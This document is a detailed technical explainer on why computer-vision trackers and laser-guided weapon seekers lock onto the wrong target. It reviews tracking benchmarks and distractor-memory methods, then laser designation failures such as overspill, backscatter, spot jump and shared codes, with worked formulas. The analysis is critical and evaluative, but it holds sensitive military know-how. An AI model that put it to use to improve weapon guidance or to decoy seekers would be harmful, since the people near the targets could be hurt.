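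DAM4SAM divides the memory into two parts. Three places hold recent views of the target, to keep the outline accurate. Three others, alongside the permanent first frame, hold anchor frames, in which the tracker outlined the target correctly while a lookalike stood nearby. An anchor frame shows the lookalike as background, so later comparisons with the memory count against the lookalike. To find anchor frames, the program draws one box around the chosen outline and another around that outline plus the largest piece of a rejected one. If the second box is much larger, the rejected outline includes something else. The program stores the frame only when the chosen outline also has a high estimate and is about the same size as in recent frames.

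The last condition, stable tracking, turned a loss into a gain. The tracker scored 66.7 out of 100 for overall quality without anchor frames, 64.4 when it stored every frame in which the outlines disagreed, and 69.4 when it also required stable tracking. Outlines can disagree because the tracker has drawn the target badly, and storing such a frame preserves the mistake. The condition still depends on the tracker's own estimate, so after the tracker confidently swaps to the wrong object, an anchor frame would record the operator's chosen truck as background.

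To test the idea, Videnović and colleagues assembled DiDi, a "distractor-distilled" dataset. They started with 808 videos from the test and validation sets of existing benchmarks, but modern trackers handle many of these easily. They used a separate network to compare each part of every frame with the true target, and counted a frame as containing distractors if the similar area outside the target was more than half as large as the similar area inside it. They kept the 180 videos in which at least a third of the frames contained distractors, for a total of 274,882 frames. Their quality score summarises tracking over the whole video, accuracy is the average overlap while tracking succeeds, and robustness is the share of frames tracked successfully.

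| Tracker | Quality | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | 46.5 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| KeepTrack | 50.2 | 64.6 | 74.8 |
| ODTrack | 60.8 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| EdgeTAM | 56.6 | 67.3 | 82.1 |
| EdgeTAM with distractor memory | 59.1 | 66.9 | 85.8 |
| SAM2.1, largest version | 64.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 |
| DAM4SAM, largest version | 69.4 | 72.7 | 94.4 |

The distractor memory hardly changed accuracy but cut the largest tracker's failures from 11.3 to 5.6 percent of frames. In one video, the target zebra is partly hidden and SAM2.1 switches to another zebra, while DAM4SAM stays on the visible part of the target. In another, a similar fish swims in front of the target and SAM2.1 switches to it. ODTrack, which explicitly handles distractors, beats the similarly complex SeqTrack by 2 to 6 percent on three ordinary benchmarks and by 15 percent on DiDi, so ordinary benchmarks understate how much lookalikes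 matter.

DiDi is limited as evidence about weapons. Of its 180 videos, 56 come from an underwater collection and 86 from LaSOT. The scores rank trackers on difficult scenes, but they don't estimate how often a seeker would confuse two trucks. The largest models are also unrealistic for a small drone. EdgeTAM runs at 15 frames a second on an iPhone, compared with 0.7 for SAM2, but it failed in about one frame in seven even with the distractor memory.

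When a tracker follows part of an object, it can be confused by a similar region on the same object, which Videnović and colleagues call an internal distractor. They call a separate lookalike an external distractor. When the target was a flamingo's head, SAM2.1 tended to jump to the beak or spread to the whole bird. Similarly, if an operator marked the gun on a vehicle, the box might grow to cover the whole vehicle. The weapon could then miss the gun but would still be on the right vehicle, whereas an external distractor can lead it to strike the wrong object.

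The distractor memory helps less with SAM3, the newer model. Alansari and colleagues measured 70.9 on DiDi for SAM3 alone and 72.1 with the DAM4SAM memory. Čížek, Straka and colleagues (2026), in *SAM3RL*, got 71.4 and 71.8 in their own version of the same test. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to train a small network to choose which frame to drop from memory, and this tracker scored 72.0. All seven SAM3 trackers they compared scored between 70.8 and 72.0, which suggests that the remaining errors on DiDi depend little on which frames are stored.

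### A phone-sized tracker and a test with horses

*EdgeDAM* (Raza, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to a lighter tracker that uses boxes instead of outlines and runs at 25 frames a second on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. A simple score-map tracker follows the target, and a detector trained to find objects of any category proposes boxes every few frames. The program stores recent boxes that fit the track, along with stable views for finding the target again if it is lost. It also records the appearance of objects that overlap the target, and lowers the score of any candidate that resembles them when it searches for a lost target. When two or more detections overlap the current box, it stops relying on the match and moves a slightly enlarged box along the estimated path until it can identify the target again.

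Raza and colleagues tested the program's parts on 35,000 frames of horses and riders. The simple tracker alone recovered from 18 percent of occlusions. Adding the detector raised this to 53 percent, the recent boxes to 71, the recovery store to 89, and the held box to 97. The program represents appearance only with a tiny grey patch and a colour histogram. This may be enough to tell apart horses of different colours, but two army trucks in the same paint would have almost the same histogram.

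A smaller test varied the number of horses in the scene from one to three. In eight of its nine runs, the tracker recovered from every occlusion. In the ninth, with three horses and the largest memory, it recovered from two of three. Raza and colleagues attribute the failure to outdated entries in the memory. The test can't confirm that, because they raised the memory size and the number of occlusions together, with one occlusion for the smallest memory, two for the middle one and three for the largest. With the largest memory, the tracker also recovered from all three occlusions in the scenes with one and two horses, so the extra horse may have mattered as much. Across all nine runs, the tracker failed once in 18 occlusions. If those were independent trials, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 27 percent.

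EdgeDAM's DiDi score needs more caution. EdgeDAM reports a quality of 92.6, far above DAM4SAM's 69.4, and no independent group has reproduced it. For the other trackers in the comparison, quality is close to accuracy multiplied by robustness. DAM4SAM's product is 68.6. EdgeDAM's is 85.8, almost seven points below its reported quality.

### When the distractor is the background

A tracker can also lose its target in the background. *Shallow Cue Guided Deep Visual Tracking* describes a motorcycle video in which the map goes wrong, possibly because the rider and the wall have similar colour and texture. Videnović and colleagues show DAM4SAM following a white rabbit in front of an avalanche for nearly half the video before losing it against the snow. They add that such cases are very hard for people too.

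Camouflage should weaken the distractor memory's warning signal. When the distractor is a second zebra, the rejected outline has a definite shape, and the program can compare its box with the target's. Snow has no such shape, so the score map may contain a broad raised area or many small peaks instead of two clear ones. The box can then slide gradually across the map, so the resemblance leads to track drift.

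Background clutter and low resolution lower tracking scores less than complete camouflage does. On LaSOT, DAM4SAM's overlap score was 75.1 overall, 70.8 on videos with background clutter and 69.2 on low-resolution ones. SAM2.1 scored 70.0, 65.3 and 61.5 respectively. The distractor memory therefore helped more on low-resolution videos (7.7 points) than on cluttered ones (5.5).

Thermal cameras have a similar problem. They form a picture from the heat that surfaces radiate, so a truck stands out only if it appears warmer or cooler than the ground around it. A parked truck and the ground warm and cool at different rates, so their apparent temperatures can cross around sunrise and sunset, an effect called thermal crossover. The truck then blends into the ground, its peak in the score map drops toward the surrounding level, and a warm rock or a patch of ground that holds its heat can score higher.

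DiDi's videos come from ordinary cameras, so its scores don't transfer to thermal seekers. A thermal picture has no colour, and a painted number like the one that identified the basketball player may not show up. A truck with a running engine is easier to find, but at long range it can appear as only a bright spot over the engine, and the truck behind it in the convoy may look the same.

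## Smoke, occlusion and finding the target again

When a truck drives into smoke, the tracker loses all evidence of where the truck is. To find it again, the software has to detect that the target is gone, predict where it may reappear, widen the search, score the candidates it finds, and then accept one or report that the target is absent. A mistake at any step can leave the tracking box on another vehicle, and the weapon will still report a lock.

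Many trackers are *short-term trackers*, which return a position in every frame, as if the target were always at least partly visible. A *long-term tracker* can also report that the target is absent, and a fully long-term tracker then searches for the target and locks on again. If the target stops inside the smoke, a short-term tracker will put its box on the smoke or on something that drives past.

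### How "absent" became a possible answer

Early benchmarks did not reward trackers for reporting that a target was absent. *Long-term Tracking in the Wild* (Valmadre, Bertinetto and colleagues, 2018) found that none of eight existing test collections labelled a target as absent. In OTB-100, a popular one, the correct box for a completely hidden object lay on top of the obstacle, so a tracker earned points for staying on the obstacle. *Tracking for Half an Hour* (2017) had begun to change this with ten very long YouTube videos, in which the target was missing from more than 16% of the labelled frames on average. When the target was out of sight, a tracker got full marks for explicitly reporting its absence and none for drawing a box.

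Valmadre and colleagues built a larger collection, OxUvA, with 366 tracks taken from 14 hours of YouTube video. The target disappears at least once in 52% of the tracks, but only 4% of the labels are "absent", so a tracker that never reports absence could still be right on up to 96% of them. To prevent that, they scored two rates separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of frames with a visible target in which the tracker reports it present and puts the box in the right place. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of frames without the target in which the tracker reports it absent. The final score is their geometric mean:

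$$\mathrm{GM} = \sqrt{\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \mathrm{TNR}}$$

A tracker that never reports the target as absent has a true negative rate (TNR) of zero and so scores zero, however well it follows visible targets. Most trackers at the time never reported absence. Among recent ones with available code, Valmadre and colleagues found only two, TLD and LCT, that determined whether the target was present.

In the same spring, *Now you see me* (Lukežič, Čehovin Zajc and colleagues, 2018) introduced a long-term benchmark for VOT, a series of tracking challenges. The benchmark has 35 videos in which targets disappear 433 times, for about 40 frames on average. The paper also replaced the division into short-term and long-term trackers with a scale of four levels. Trackers at the lowest level always return a position and ignore occlusion. Lukežič and colleagues expect them to fail the first time the target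 is occluded, because the obstacle gets into the target model. Trackers at the second level also always return a position, but they update the model only when their confidence is high. "Pseudo long-term" trackers, at the third level, can report that the target is lost but can't search for it. Trackers at the top level can report the loss and search for the target.

Lukežič and colleagues tested whether six trackers presented as long-term could find a target again, and two, LCT and PTAV, failed. Both searched only an enlarged window around the last position, while the four that passed searched the whole image. Valmadre and colleagues had described LCT as able to locate the target anywhere in the frame. *Performance Evaluation Methodology for Long-Term Visual Object Tracking* (2019) later reported this kind of test in more detail. The test used 50 artificial videos, made by repeating and padding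 frames and displacing the target, and counted how often each tracker found the target and how many frames it needed.

The two 2018 benchmarks differ in a way that matters for weapons. Lukežič and colleagues compute the overlap $\Omega_t$ between the tracker's box and the true one in each frame, with zero where either is missing, and average it in two ways:

$$\mathrm{Pr} = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_t \Omega_t, \qquad \mathrm{Re} = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_t \Omega_t, \qquad F = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Pr}\,\mathrm{Re}}{\mathrm{Pr}+\mathrm{Re}}$$

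Here $N_p$ is the number of frames in which the tracker reports a position, and $N_g$ is the number in which the target is visible. Suppose two trackers run on a 100-frame video in which the target is always visible. Both follow it perfectly for 60 frames and then lose it. For the other 40, one reports "absent" and the other follows the wrong truck. Under the OxUvA rules both have a TPR of 0.6, because a wrong box and a wrong report of absence count as the same error while the target is in view. Under the VOT rules both have a recall of 0.6, but the tracker that reported absence has a precision of 1.0 and an $F$ of 0.75, while the one that followed the wrong truck has 0.6 for both. Only the VOT measure therefore distinguishes a weapon with no target from one with the wrong target.

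The VOT measure has its own weakness because it takes each tracker's $F$ at the confidence threshold that gives the best result on the test videos. A tracker in use needs a threshold set beforehand, as does one tested on OxUvA, which requires a definite answer in every frame.

### Noticing the loss

Most trackers that can report a target as absent do so by comparing their best score with a fixed threshold. *GlobalTrack* (2019) describes a tracker that did this on OxUvA. Lukežič and colleagues point out that almost any short-term tracker can do the same, using the matching score at the position it reports.

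The method works only if the score falls when the target disappears and stays high otherwise. If the score drops merely because the truck has turned, the tracker wrongly reports a loss and starts a search, during which it may lock onto any similar truck nearby. If the score is high on the wrong object, the tracker never starts a search. SiamRPN++, for example, gave scores above 0.9 to boxes on the wrong object.

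Smoke probably makes the loss of a target harder to notice than a wall does, because it thickens gradually instead of replacing the target with something different within a few frames. A tracker that keeps updating its target model can store greyer and greyer patches, each a good match for the next, so the match score may never fall sharply. There is little direct evidence for this. The ten attributes that Lukežič and colleagues use to label their videos include full occlusion and movement out of view, but not smoke.

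A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the rate at which the tracker is right, so that nine out of ten boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are on the target. Nothing in the matching rule makes scores behave this way. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *VL-UniTrack*, tested a more modest property. Their tracker follows one target through two cameras, one on a drone and one on the ground, and during training it has to judge which camera's box is better. They compared three ways of reading this from the score maps:

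| What the program reads from the score map | Picks the better view, all pairs | Picks the better view, clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the highest peak | 66% | 74% |
| Height of the peak relative to the rest of the map | 64% | 73% |
| How widely the scores are spread (entropy) | 49% | 52% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A "clear difference" means that the two boxes' overlaps with the target differ by more than 0.05. The figures for the highest peak exclude pairs in which both cameras had nearly the same confidence. Including them lowers its accuracy from 66% to 63%. The best of these signals carries some information about tracking quality but is wrong about one time in three. Xu and colleagues tested only how well the signals rank two views of the same moment. A weapon with one camera must instead judge whether a single score is good enough, which their test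 doesn't measure.

Another approach is to train the network to estimate the target's visibility as a separate output. *CosFly-VLA* (2026) does this for a simulated drone that follows a pedestrian through city streets. Its F1 score for the answer "visible", which combines precision and recall, is 0.943 on the town used for training and 0.932 on new maps.

These scores overstate how well the model predicts visibility. If the target is visible in 85% of frames, a program that always answers "visible" gets an F1 of 0.92. The model is also given the target's true visibility in earlier frames. Copying the last known value would give the right answer in every frame except those where the target has just disappeared or reappeared, which are the frames that matter here. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, scored 0.964 and 0.929.

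### Predicting where it will come out

The simplest prediction is that the target keeps moving as it did before. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes OA-VAT, a system that steers a camera to keep one particular person or vehicle in view. While its tracker's confidence is low, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, moves the box marking the target forward at its last estimated speed. If the target stays lost, a second network plans a path for the camera around the obstacle. In a simulator with lookalikes in the scene, OA-VAT succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 87% without the filter and 85% without the path planner.

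Predicting a hidden target's position from its earlier motion fails when the target changes speed or direction, and a driver who has just entered smoke has good reason to brake or turn. OA-VAT's filter also models motion in the image, so its prediction, like SAMURAI's, can fail when the camera manoeuvres.

CosFly-VLA is an attempt to reason about the scene instead. It builds on a language model that can also read images, and was trained on about 500,000 examples, including questions about distance, height and position in aerial pictures. When the target pedestrian is hidden, the model writes out where the person was last visible, what is blocking the view and where the person will probably emerge, then moves the drone. In one example, it identifies a banner as the obstacle and extends the pedestrian's path along the pavement.

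The developers had to search separately for training examples of long occlusions because their usual selection rule discarded sequences in which the target was hidden for most of the frames. That rule is reasonable for teaching a network to follow what it sees, but it leaves out the examples that teach it to recover. With a looser rule, they found 1,307 five-frame sequences with the target hidden in four frames and 5,254 with it hidden in all five. In the ordinary test sequences for the familiar town, the target was visible throughout the preceding frames in 89.7% of sequences, so a tracker can score well on average without having learned to find a lost target.

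In complete simulated flights on the familiar town, CosFly-VLA succeeded in 74% of runs and OpenVLA, a general model for controlling robots, in 57%. On new maps, CosFly-VLA succeeded in 82% and OpenVLA in 80%, a difference of about two flights out of 90. A successful flight had to avoid collisions, keep the pedestrian visible in at least 80% of frames and end with the pedestrian in view.

We can learn little about wrong re-acquisition from these results, because the simulator gave every model the pedestrian's true past positions throughout the flight. Even if a model boxed the wrong person, its next step began from the right one, whereas a real tracker has only its own previous predictions. The paper acknowledges this, and that most of its simulated targets move simply, often at nearly constant speed. It also says that its tests of single predictions do not establish that better localisation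 reduces identity switches.

In *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SATATrack, which runs on one drone and follows another, using a written description of the target to help it remember what to look for. When the target returns after a long time, or in an unexpected place, the stored appearance and motion may be out of date and recovery can go wrong. They say the method was not designed for long-term re-detection. Its overlap score was 46.4 out of 100 over the whole benchmark and 35.1 on videos in which the target leaves the picture. On those videos it beat the next best tracker by only 0.75 points, compared with 3.0 points on videos with lookalikes. Qiao and colleagues attribute the small gain to the lack of a separate search component and conclude that no tracker can fully make up for missing visual evidence without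 one.

### Widening the search

The longer the target stays hidden, the larger the area it could have reached. Suppose a vehicle can drive at 10 metres a second across open ground in any direction. After five seconds it is within 50 metres of its last position, an area of about 7,900 square metres. After ten seconds the area is about 31,400 square metres, four times as large. If similar vehicles are spread evenly over the ground, the number inside the search area also quadruples.

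On a single road, the area where the target could be grows more slowly, because the vehicle can only go forwards or back. But the weapon's image covers less ground as the weapon approaches, so the target may leave the smoke outside the image. Any match found by searching the whole image would then be the wrong object.

GlobalTrack searches the whole image in every frame and, unlike most trackers, does not favour the target's last position. On TLP, a set of 50 videos averaging 13,529 frames, it beat the best earlier tracker by about 11 points. In videos that long, a tracker confined to a small window can stay lost for thousands of frames. However, any search of the whole frame brings in more distractors, and GlobalTrack gives a truck that has just come out of the smoke where the target went in no preference over a similar truck at the far edge of the picture.

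Valmadre and colleagues added a search that needed less computation to an existing tracker, SiamFC, to have another program that could report a target absent. When the tracker's highest score fell below a threshold, it switched to an "absent" state and searched a randomly placed window in each frame. It resumed tracking as soon as something in a window scored above the threshold. The procedure sets no limit on how long the search may last or how far from the target's last position a match may be.

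### Accepting a candidate

In an invented example, a targeted truck drives into smoke where there is one similar truck. A single vehicle comes out, and it is equally likely to be either truck. The matcher accepts the target 90% of the time and the lookalike 30% of the time.

Over 100 such events, the target comes out 50 times and the matcher accepts it 45 times. The lookalike comes out the other 50 times and the matcher accepts it 15 times. So 15 of the 60 new locks, a quarter, are on the wrong truck. With three lookalikes, each as likely as the target to be the one that emerges, the target comes out 25 times in 100. On average, the matcher accepts the target 22.5 times and a lookalike $75 \times 0.3 = 22.5$ times. Half of the new locks are then wrong, although the matcher's acceptance rates are the same as before.

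In general, if the matcher accepts the target with probability $h$ and a lookalike with probability $f$, and there are $n$ lookalikes each as likely as the target to emerge, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{n f}{h + n f}$$

A stricter matcher reduces wrong locks. The table shows this for another invented matcher, which accepts the target 60% of the time and a lookalike 5% of the time.

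| Lookalikes | Wrong locks, matcher accepting 90% and 30% | Wrong locks, matcher accepting 60% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | 75% | 43% |

The stricter matcher also rejects the real target four times in ten. Neither column can be calculated from the matcher's score alone, because $n$ depends on the traffic. Being right about 90% of targets on a test set doesn't show how many similar trucks were in the smoke. An operator who watched the convoy drive in might have a fair idea of $n$, but the designation includes only a box.

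The example assumes a single decision. A tracker that keeps searching makes a new one in every frame, so the chance of a false match grows. If a lookalike had a 5% chance of passing the threshold in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would pass at least once in a second of video (30 frames) with probability $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. Successive frames look much alike, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps far lower for a truck standing still. But a lookalike that turns or comes out of shadow gives the matcher new views. SiamFC's added search, which stops at the first score above the threshold, runs this risk whenever the real target doesn't come back.

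OA-VAT uses a more careful acceptance step. It generates extra views of a reference picture of the target, such as mirror images, to build an average description. When it has no box around the target, it outlines every object of the target's category and picks the one most similar to the description, if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In one crowded video, the extra views widened the gap between the average similarity scores of the right person and lookalikes from 0.08 to 0.28. They also raised the success rate in the simulator from 87% to 93%.

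OA-VAT does not account for how close the second-best match was, just like a tracker that takes the highest peak in its score map. It also keeps averaging new views into its description of the target after locking on, so a wrong match with a high score can corrupt the description, as it would any running average.

Sun and colleagues' success rates don't measure correct re-acquisition either. A simulated run ended early only if the target stayed out of view for more than 50 steps in a row, and it counted as a success if it lasted 500 steps. A run could therefore succeed even if the camera followed the wrong person for a while, as long as the right one stayed somewhere in the picture. In trials on a small real drone, a DJI Tello, OA-VAT succeeded 81.6% of the time and the best competing system 18.9%. The drone sent its video by Wi-Fi to a ground station with a desktop graphics processor, which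 did all the computing and sent commands back. This arrangement would fail if an attack drone's link were jammed, which is when the drone most depends on its own software.

Qiao and colleagues call the result of accepting the wrong object an "incorrect but visually plausible localization". In their case the lookalikes are other drones, or background structures shaped like one, and the tracker can respond to them about as strongly as to the target. A person looking at the picture afterwards might be no better able to spot the error, especially if they had not followed the target into the smoke.

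Xu and colleagues' tracker uses two cameras, so it can follow the target in one view while the other is blocked, and use the working view to help find the target again in the blocked one. On videos with full occlusion, its overlap score was 55.2 out of 100, compared with 51.0 for the best competing tracker, though it averaged 71.1 over the whole test set. It could still drift temporarily when both cameras lost sight of the target at once, for instance when the target was tiny in one view and hidden in the other.

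A tracker that finds no convincing candidate can keep reporting the target as absent. A camera that does this loses a few seconds of video. A weapon in its last seconds of flight has to act in the meantime, so its designers must decide in advance whether it will keep searching, use a fixed aim point or abort.

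## When a laser spot falls on the wrong place

Some weapons don't need to recognise a target because a person marks it with a laser. In *semi-active laser guidance*, someone in an aircraft or on the ground keeps a laser pointed at the object while the weapon flies, and the seeker steers the weapon toward the reflected light. The method is called "semi-active" because the seeker only receives light, while a separate device, the *designator*, emits it.

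A laser seeker stores no target model, so bad updates can't corrupt one. It can tell apart two identical trucks side by side because only one of them reflects the laser. If dust hides the spot for a second, the seeker can find it again without choosing among lookalikes. But the operator has to keep the laser on the target until impact, rather than marking it once by drawing a box, and the weapon follows the spot wherever it falls.

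### What the seeker follows

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999), a US military manual, gives the fullest public description of laser designation. A designator sends out laser pulses at a set rate, which serves as a code, and the weapon's seeker ignores pulses at other rates. The seeker calculates a direction from the matching pulses, and the weapon turns that way without identifying the object that reflected them.

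Light with the right code often comes back from more than one place, and the manual describes three ways the seeker selects a return: it locks onto the first that is strong enough, the most powerful in view, or, in a list of lock-on errors, the farthest that is strong enough. These rules can lead to different places in the same scene, and which one applies presumably depends on the seeker's design.

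### How wide the spot is

A laser beam spreads slightly as it travels. If $\theta$ is the spread in radians and $R$ the distance to the target, the width of the spot is about

$$w \approx R\,\theta$$

A beam that spreads by 0.2 milliradians (0.0002 radians) makes a spot 1 metre wide at 5 kilometres. That holds for a surface facing the designator. If the beam meets the surface at a shallow angle $\alpha$, the spot stretches along it to

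$$L \approx \frac{w}{\sin \alpha}$$

A 1-metre spot becomes almost 6 metres long when the beam meets a surface at 10 degrees. The whole spot may fit on a truck's side but not on its flat roof or the road in front of it.

Tactical Air Command's *Laser Guided Bombs* (1985), an earlier US pamphlet, gives the example of a 1-milliradian beam aimed from 3 kilometres away at a box 3 metres wide and 3 metres high. At that distance, the spot is as wide and as tall as the box. The 1999 manual advises that the spot should ideally cover no more than half of the target's surface. For this box, the spot could be at most about 2.4 metres across, so the laser would have to be within about 2.4 kilometres.

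The beam also shakes, which the manual calls *spot jitter*. If it wanders by up to $\delta$ on either side of the aim point, the whole spot stays on a target of height $h$ only while

$$R\,(\theta + 2\delta) \le h$$

If the laser beam spreads by 0.2 milliradians and shakes by 0.1 milliradians (an invented figure), the whole spot stays on a vehicle 2.4 metres high out to 6 kilometres. Beyond that, some of the light misses even when the operator aims at the vehicle's centre.

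### Overspill

In the manual, "spillover" means any light that misses the target. Overspill is the part that passes the target and lights whatever lies behind it, and underspill is the part that falls short.

Overspill can land far beyond the target. If a designator on a hill points down at a truck at an angle of 2 degrees, light that just clears the truck's roof, 3 metres up, reaches level ground about 86 metres farther on. There, a 1-metre beam makes a streak about 29 metres long. A wall or another vehicle in between would catch the light first.

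The surface behind can also reflect better than the target. The manual estimates that dirty olive-drab metal reflects 2 to 30 percent of the laser light, vegetation 30 to 70 percent and brick 55 to 90 percent. Let $f$ be the share of the beam that passes the target, and let $\rho_t$ and $\rho_b$ be the shares of light that the target and the background reflect. Ignoring differences in direction and distance, the background returns more light than the target when

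$$f > \frac{\rho_t}{\rho_t + \rho_b}$$

If a truck reflects 10 percent of the laser light and the bushes behind it reflect 50 percent, the bushes will look brighter once more than one sixth of the beam spills onto them. A seeker that follows the strongest return would then steer for the bushes, and one that averages the light it receives would aim somewhere between the two.

One way the manual recommends preventing lock-on errors is to aim at the middle of the target, which reduces overspill. But its general rule is to aim at the top third, because seekers usually look down from above and see that part best. On a truck 3 metres high, a spot in the middle has 1.5 metres of truck above its centre, while a spot in the centre of the top third has only half a metre. A 1-metre spot aimed there would spill over the top if the beam shook upward at all.

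### Backscatter

*Backscatter* is laser light that dust, smoke, haze or cloud sends back toward the seeker before the beam reaches the target. The manual says it can cause a false lock near the designator even on a clear day.

A weapon that locks onto light scattered near the designator flies toward the operator, and distance explains much of this danger. The light a seeker receives from a small reflecting patch falls with the square of the distance between them. Suppose an operator is 5 kilometres from the target and the weapon comes in from behind the operator, 6 kilometres from the target. The seeker is then only 1 kilometre from the designator, and light scattered there reaches it $6^2 = 36$ times as strong as the same amount of light from the target. If the target reflects 10 percent of the beam, a puff of dust in front of the designator that sends back about 0.3 percent looks equally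 bright. The real figure also depends on the directions in which the dust and the target scatter light.

The manual's main precaution is that aircraft should not attack from inside a safety zone, a cone generally 20 degrees wide around the line from the target to the designator. Staying out of it keeps the designator away from the centre of the seeker's view. However, the reflection usually weakens if the aircraft goes too far round to the side. The manual also advises operators to hide the designator from the seeker behind terrain, vegetation or a tarpaulin.

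The wording of these precautions grew more cautious. In 1985, Tactical Air Command presented screening the designator as a way to prevent a lock on it. In 1999, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that screening helps to minimise the problem, but warned that it guarantees nothing. They also warned that the safety zone is not absolute protection, because *laser spot trackers*, sensors that show an aircraft's crew where a laser spot is, had locked onto scattered light in front of the designator from outside the zone. Other trackers had shifted from the target to the designator itself. The manual reports these as actual events but gives no dates or numbers.

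The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have since moved the laser manual into an appendix of their general publication on fire support. They dropped the tactical detail from a later edition because the individual services publish it. Their doctrine on close air support still includes the safety zone, with a revised definition. *Document 316-98*, a safety standard for laser ranges, also includes exclusion cones to stop weapons from homing on an aircraft that is designating a target.

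### Spot jump

In *spot jump*, the reflection that the seeker follows moves suddenly from one surface to another. This can happen when the beam slips over an edge. While the spot slides across a truck's side, the reflection moves smoothly and the weapon stays on the truck. When the spot passes the roof or front bumper, it lands on the next surface behind, which may be dozens of metres away.

The spot is more likely to slip off a moving target. Suppose an operator is tracking a 7-metre truck from the side, with a 1-metre spot on its middle. The truck brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the operator keeps swinging the designator at the old speed. After one second the spot is 3 metres ahead of the truck's middle, and the spot's leading edge is at the front bumper. After 1.2 seconds the spot is 4.3 metres ahead and entirely off the truck.

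The brightest reflection can also move while the beam stays on the target. Most surfaces scatter some light in all directions but reflect the most at the mirror angle. Glass and bare metal send nearly all the reflected light into a narrow beam. When a vehicle turns, a door that was reflecting light toward the seeker may start reflecting it elsewhere, and a dull surface catching a little stray light may become the brightest thing in the seeker's view.

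### Blocked lines of sight and wrong codes

Laser guidance needs two clear lines of sight, one from the designator to the target and another from the target to the seeker. If the beam hits the side of a building that faces away from the weapon, the second line is blocked and the seeker receives no light directly from the spot. Both US publications call this the "podium effect". In the 1999 manual's example, an aircraft launches a weapon and then turns, which moves the laser spot to a side of the target that the weapon can't see.

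Some targets return almost no light. A beam that enters a tunnel mouth, a dark window or the running gear of a tank may not reflect back out, which the manual calls "entrapment". Crews therefore aim at a nearby surface, such as the rock just above a tunnel entrance, and intend the weapon to strike there rather than on the target itself.

A complete block normally leaves the seeker without a lock. A partial block is more likely to produce a lock on the wrong object. If the target hides the main spot from the seeker, but light spilling past the target hits a wall the seeker can see, the seeker may receive only the reflection from the wall. Cloud also shortens the time available, because a bomb falling through it finds the spot only after coming out the bottom.

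Codes can fail in two ways. If the designator and the seeker have different codes, the seeker doesn't respond to the spot, and the weapon has nothing to follow. If two teams in the same area use the same code, the seeker may follow the wrong team's spot, and the weapon would then hit that team's target instead of the one its crew intended. A code identifies which designators and seekers work together, but it carries no information about the target.

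To prevent this, the Joint Chiefs' manual has a central staff hand out blocks of codes, which each level of command divides among its units. When several aircraft attack different targets together, their equipment must have different codes so that they don't all lock onto the same target. In 1999, ground crews set most laser-guided bombs' codes before take-off and nobody could change them in the air, so the team on the ground had to match its code to the bomb's.

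The manual also discourages using two designators with the same code on one target. A second beam can keep a weapon guided when the first fails, but its backscatter can also pull the weapon off the target.

### What the investigations found

Two US mishaps with laser-guided bombs have causes that investigators established, and neither was a spot in the wrong place.

On 6 November 2019, an F-16 from Misawa Air Base in Japan released an inert bomb that landed outside the Draughon bombing range. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft were using "buddy lase", in which other aircraft guide the bomb after its release, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-16's pilot had selected a point about 3.4 miles from the intended target. Investigators concluded that poor communication led the pilot to release the bomb without confirming that this point was the target the other formation was guiding it to,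 according to Pacific Air Forces' *Air Force releases findings on 2019 Misawa F-16CM mishap*. A seeker can detect a laser spot only within a limited area, so the bomb's seeker probably never detected this one.

StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009) describes a US Navy investigation into a laser-guided bomb from an F/A-18F that missed by more than 3 kilometres. The bomb landed about 1,500 metres outside the range and started a fire that burned 257 acres. According to this second-hand account, the crew released the bomb before it was in the proper mode, after skipping the checklist and sleeping little the night before.

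Both bombs failed before laser guidance had properly begun. No official finding in either case supports overspill, backscatter, spot jump or a wrong code as the cause, and the manual's remarks about trackers that locked onto the designator don't describe any particular strike. The optics and the doctrine show that these failures are possible, but give no basis for estimating how often they cause a weapon to hit the wrong object.

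Laser guidance performed worse in the 1991 Gulf War than advertised, but the results don't separate the causes. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 1996 that pilots found laser, infrared and television systems seriously degraded by cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity. In 1997 GAO rejected the claim that one laser-guided bomb was enough for one target. On average, the air forces had dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed. These tonnages don't give a miss rate, because commanders may send several bombs at a large target or attack it again without knowing that the first bomb worked.

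### What the person holding the laser can see

The laser beam is invisible to the eye, and the crosshairs in the operator's sight show only where the laser should be pointing. In most errors, therefore, the operator sees the crosshairs on the target while the laser spot is somewhere else.

| Error | What the operator sees | What the seeker receives |
|---|---|---|
| The beam slides off the target | Crosshairs leaving the target | Light from whatever is behind it |
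| The laser and the sight are out of line | Crosshairs steady on the target | Light from a point to one side |
| Dust scatters the beam near the designator | The target, perhaps through haze | Strong light from near the operator |
| The spot is on a side hidden from the seeker | The target in clear view | Little light, or only stray light |
| Another team is using the same code | The correct target | Possibly the other team's spot |

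Only the first error is plainly visible in the sight, and the operator can correct it by moving the designator. The 1999 manual gives a figure of 0.15 milliradians for how well the laser stays aligned with the sight in three of the five portable designators it compares. At 5 kilometres, a misalignment of that size moves the spot 75 centimetres, enough to put much of a 1-metre spot over the edge of a small vehicle. Some designators of the time had no way to check the alignment in the field. Ordinary night-vision goggles didn't show the spot, although one designator had a special night sight that did.

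A drone operator with a working video link can see the tracking box move onto the wrong truck. An operator with a laser gets no such warning, because the weapon sends nothing back to the sight. If a bomb is homing on a dust cloud, the operator cannot tell until its path looks wrong.

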